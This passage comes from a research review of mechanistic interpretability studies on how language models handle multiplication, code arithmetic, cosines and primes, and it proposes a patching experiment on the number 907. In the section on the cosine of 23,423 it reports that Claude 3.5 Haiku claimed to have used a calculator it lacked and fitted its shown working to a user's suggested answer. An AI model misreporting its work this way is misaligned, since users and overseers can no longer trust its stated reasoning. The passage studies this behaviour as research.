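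Older models failed to use even the last digit reliably. Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2024), in *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily*, ran multiplication problems many times with random parts of the network switched off, to measure how confident the models were in each digit of the answer. The table shows the average confidence in the correct digit for ten products of two five-digit numbers:

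| Model | First digit | Last digit | Last digit, with all earlier digits supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.86 | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.99 | 0.22 | 0.55 |

Gambardella and colleagues think the models find the first digit by rounding. For 592 × 392 = 232,064, rounding gives 600 × 400 = 240,000, which also starts with 2. The last digit needs only 2 × 2 = 4, and these models' tokenizers make it a separate token. Part of the models' low confidence in the last digit comes from uncertainty about the answer's length. In this example, the most likely output after five digits was the end of the answer. Supplying the earlier digits raises confidence, perhaps because it makes it clearer that one more digit is due, but confidence stays far below certainty.

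Newer models are better at small products but still worse at them than at sums. Štefánik and colleagues could recover nearly all sums below 1,000 but only about 80% of products from the final representations of a one-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

### Code

When Naganna and colleagues gave three Llama 3 models the same problems as symbols, Python code and word problems, the format made a large difference to accuracy, especially in multiplication:

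| Model | Symbols | Python code | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 21.0% | 73.3% | 48.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 65.0% | 90.3% | 49.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.4% | 96.9% | 65.3% |

To find out whether the formats use the same neurons, the researchers ranked neurons by how much they affected the answer on 100 problems that the model solved for each format and operation. In Llama 3 8B, the lists for the three formats overlapped most when they included only the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer. In the later layers, removing the neurons that all three lists shared greatly weakened the correct answer, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect. Keeping only the shared neurons in those layers preserved nearly all of the model's performance on addition and subtraction when each list included the top 100 to 500 neurons per layer, but multiplication and division required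 more neurons per layer.

Copying the shared neurons' activations from a successful format into a failed one had corrected nearly all failed sums. It also corrected 80% to 85% of multiplication errors, while copying random neurons' activations corrected almost none. As with sums, this shows that the formats share neurons that output the answer, but it doesn't show how the model computes it.

Each Python prompt contained a single operation. Lindsey and colleagues studied a prompt with two, "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", which Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes with 27. In the attribution graph, the features for 4 + 5 raise the logit of 9, as they would if the prompt contained only the sum, and also activate features that use 9 as an intermediate result. Other features, which respond to the type of expression, favour the second effect. The model seems to reuse its addition features inside a longer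 calculation, though Lindsey and colleagues call this graph only suggestive.

Both studies concern code that the model can evaluate in one pass. Guessing what a program prints after twenty iterations of a loop may involve different features, because the model can't carry out every step and has to estimate the result.

### The cosine of 23,423

Lindsey and colleagues also gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a calculation involving cos(23423), which it couldn't work out in a single pass. The model gave an answer and wrote that it had used a calculator, although it didn't have one. The attribution graph shows no sign of a real calculation, so the answer appears to be a guess.

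The graph leaves out part of the computation, and Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model might still favour some digits for statistical reasons. The cosine of a random angle is more likely to be near 1 or −1 than near 0. About 29% of cosines have an absolute value between 0.9 and 1, and only 6% have one between 0 and 0.1. Favouring the more common digits is a heuristic that takes little computation, like the one for the first digit of a large power of 3. Remainders don't help here because the cosine repeats every 2π, or about 6.283, so numbers that end in 3 are spread around its whole cycle.

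In a second version of the prompt, the user claimed they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model gave the cosine as 0.8, and its last step was to multiply this by 5, which gives exactly 4. According to the graph, it got 0.8 by dividing the user's 4 by 5. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved the model's value for the cosine away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's suggestion, the model's working changed to match it.

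The true cosine is about 0.755 (in radians), so 0.8 might have looked like a good estimate if the user's suggestion had not been varied. On a comparison problem that needed the square root of 0.64, the model found the right root whatever the user suggested. A guess can therefore come entirely from the prompt, even when the model writes out steps that look like a calculation.

### Primes

Kantamneni and Tegmark changed GPT-J's answers to "a mod 2" by patching in fitted circles. This is the closest result for primes, but parity is only a small part of judging whether a number is prime, and nobody seems to have run the same experiment on a question about primes.

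*The Representational Geometry of Number* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) examined models' activations in sentences about primes. The study gave four models sentences such as "Example of prime value is 5" and recorded the activation vector at the number, for the numbers 1 to 9. In Qwen2.5-Math, the direction that tracks magnitude was at an angle of 68.8° to the direction from the average prime to the average composite (a product of smaller numbers). The corresponding angle for odd and even numbers was 88.8°, so parity was almost independent of magnitude.

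The average size of the numbers in each group could explain both angles. The primes below 10 average 4.25 and the composites 6.75, so a direction from one group to the other will partly follow magnitude whether or not the model represents primality. The odd numbers from 1 to 9 and the even ones both average 5, so the parity direction should be close to a right angle with magnitude. The sentence also mentions primes before it gives the number, and the model doesn't have to judge anything. With only nine numbers, Hu and colleagues can't show that the model has a feature for primes in general.

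Other evidence comes from asking models for random numbers. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, calculated the exact probability that open models with up to eight billion parameters give to each number when prompted for a random integer between 1 and some limit. With a limit of 100, models trained to follow instructions almost never chose multiples of 10, and most gave odd numbers a higher probability than even ones. Primes also seemed more likely than non-primes. After excluding multiples of 5, the two ends of the range and each model's most probable number, the median ratio of a prime's probability to a non-prime's was 2.1 for numbers up to 30 and 1.5 for numbers up to 100. In models without this training, the ratio was close to 1.

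But a model that avoids multiples of 3 would produce nearly the same ratios. Up to 30, the only non-primes left in the comparison are 9, 21 and 27, all multiples of 3. Up to 100, 13 of the 16 are multiples of 3, and the others are 49, 77 and 91. Ansari leaves the question unresolved and suggests extending the range to 1,000, which includes 100 composites not divisible by 2, 3 or 5.

*When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026) uses interventions to study numerical preferences, but choosing a number is a different task from judging whether it is prime. Even a clear preference for primes wouldn't show that a model can recognise them. People often pick numbers like 7 and 17 when asked for a random one, and the model may have learned the habit from them.

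### What else could produce a guess about primes?

A model could have memorised which numbers below 1,000 are prime, without using remainders, because lists of these primes are common in text. In *Learning Mathematical Properties of Integers* (2021), probes for primality and for divisibility by 2, 3 and 4 generally did no better than chance on ordinary word embeddings, but did much better on embeddings trained on the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. The encyclopedia contains many lists of primes and multiples, so the embeddings may record which lists a number appears in.

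A model asked whether numbers are prime may give the same answer for every number, or for every number of a certain kind. *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (2023) gives two examples of GPT-4's answers, for the primes 7,937 and 2,647. A model that always said "yes" would get both right, and would score 100% on any test that contained only primes. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a model can tell primes from composites unless the test includes both, preferably with composites that have no obvious factors.

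In those two examples, GPT-4 reasoned in writing rather than guessing. It listed the primes up to about the square root of each number and concluded that none of them divided it. It made a mistake in each example, but neither affects the conclusion. For 7,937, it stopped at 83 but should also have checked 89, since 89 × 89 is only 7,921. For 2,647, it gave 2647/7 as 377.857 instead of 378.143. Because the model produces answers like these over many forward passes, we can't tell from them what it would guess in a single pass.

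**Associations between tokens.** Models may give some answers because tokens in the prompt often lead to certain words. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) examines a model that said 10,463 was not prime and factorised it as 103 × 101. But 10,463 is prime, and 103 × 101 is 10,403. The paper traces the false factors to the tokens "104", "63" and "prime". Scrambled prompts containing these tokens often produced parts of the same factorisation. For example, "FACT pumps10310463" led the model to factorise 10,310,463 as 103 × 100,101.

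That last prompt contains the digits 103, so the model may have copied them. The model could also have made the original mistake by checking the product only by its magnitude and certain remainders. The numbers 10,403 and 10,463 differ by 60, which is less than 1% of either, and they have the same remainders mod 2, 3, 4, 5, 10 and 20, so this check would accept the wrong product. Scrambling the prompt can't separate this explanation from token associations, because the scrambled prompts keep both the final digits and the tokens.

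### Changing the last digit of 907

Patching could separate most of these explanations. Llama 3 8B would be a good model for this, because it has a single token for every number below 1,000, and probes can read remainders mod 2, 3, 5 and 10 from its embeddings but not mod 7.

A researcher would ask a model "Is 907 a prime number?" and measure the probability of "yes" as a share of "yes" and "no" together. Using the probabilities for the first word of the answer keeps the model from reasoning in writing first. The researcher would also need to add up the probabilities of different spellings of the same answer, such as "yes" with and without a space in front, as Ansari's study did.

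The next step is to give 907 the last digit of 905 while leaving its magnitude alone. At the token for 907, in an early layer, the researcher would change the circles of period 5 and 10:

new vector = old vector + C × [B(905) − B(907)]

B lists the number's cosines and sines for these periods, and C contains the matching directions from a fitted helix. On the period-10 circle, this moves the number from 252° to 180°. The period-2 part stays the same because both numbers are odd, so testing parity would require a separate test with an even number.

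If the model's guess depends on these circles, "yes" should become much less likely. Of the 100 numbers below 1,000 that end in 7, 46 are prime, but only one of the 100 that end in 5 is. For someone who knew only the last digit and these frequencies, changing it from 7 to 5 would lower the probability of "yes" from 46% to 1%.

"Yes" might also become less likely because the patch damages the vector. The number 909 is a good control for this because it is as far from 907 as 905 is, so on ideal circles the change has the same size in the opposite direction, from 252° to 324°. But 38 of the 100 numbers ending in 9 are prime, so the same guesser's probability of "yes" would drop only from 46% to 38%.

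The explanations also make different predictions about 929 and 989. These numbers share all the remainders that probes can easily read, but 929 is prime and 989 is 23 × 43.

| Source of the guess | 929 compared with 989 | 907 with the circles of 905 | 907 with the circles of 909 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-digit circles | about the same | "yes" falls sharply | "yes" falls slightly |
| Memorised list | "yes" more likely for 929 | little change, or some damage | about the same as for 905 |
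| Same default answer for every number | the same | no change | no change |
| Token associations | may differ either way | little change, or some damage | about the same as for 905 |

The comparison should cover many numbers, since a model could have memorized the answer for any one of them. It should also include both primes and composites that end in 7.

The same test would be worth running on the remainder mod 3, because that remainder improves a guess that already uses the last digit. The number 907 leaves a remainder of 1, and changing this to 0 or 2 takes a turn of 120° in either case. Only the change to 0 should make "yes" less likely, because it would represent 907 as a multiple of 3. Llama 3.1 8B often fails when asked for remainders directly, but its close relative might still use this one to guess.

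Changing a period-7 component by the same amount would be a further control. Probes can't recover the remainder mod 7 in this model, so the change should have no specific effect. The researcher should also try the last-digit patch on "907+1=". If the answer changes from 908 to 906, the patch works, and an unchanged answer to the prime question would be informative. If it doesn't change, the model may be getting the last digit from elsewhere in the vector.

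The circles should stay at their natural size, unlike in several of the earlier experiments. To measure how much they contribute, one could compare the fall in "yes" with the difference between real numbers:

share explained = (P(907) − P(907 patched)) / (P(907) − P(905))

where P is the probability of "yes". A share near 1 would mean that the circles account for nearly all of the difference between the model's guesses for 907 and 905.

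Finally, the researcher should change the two circles separately as well as together. If only the period-10 circle moves, the period-5 circle still indicates a number ending in 2 or 7, and later layers may use either one. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) shows that patching one place at a time can miss such interactions. In 171 of 185 runs on GPT-2 small and two Qwen models, the mean square of the predicted interaction between two places was more than ten times as large when both were patched at once. Weak effects from changing each circle separately would therefore not rule out a strong effect from changing both.
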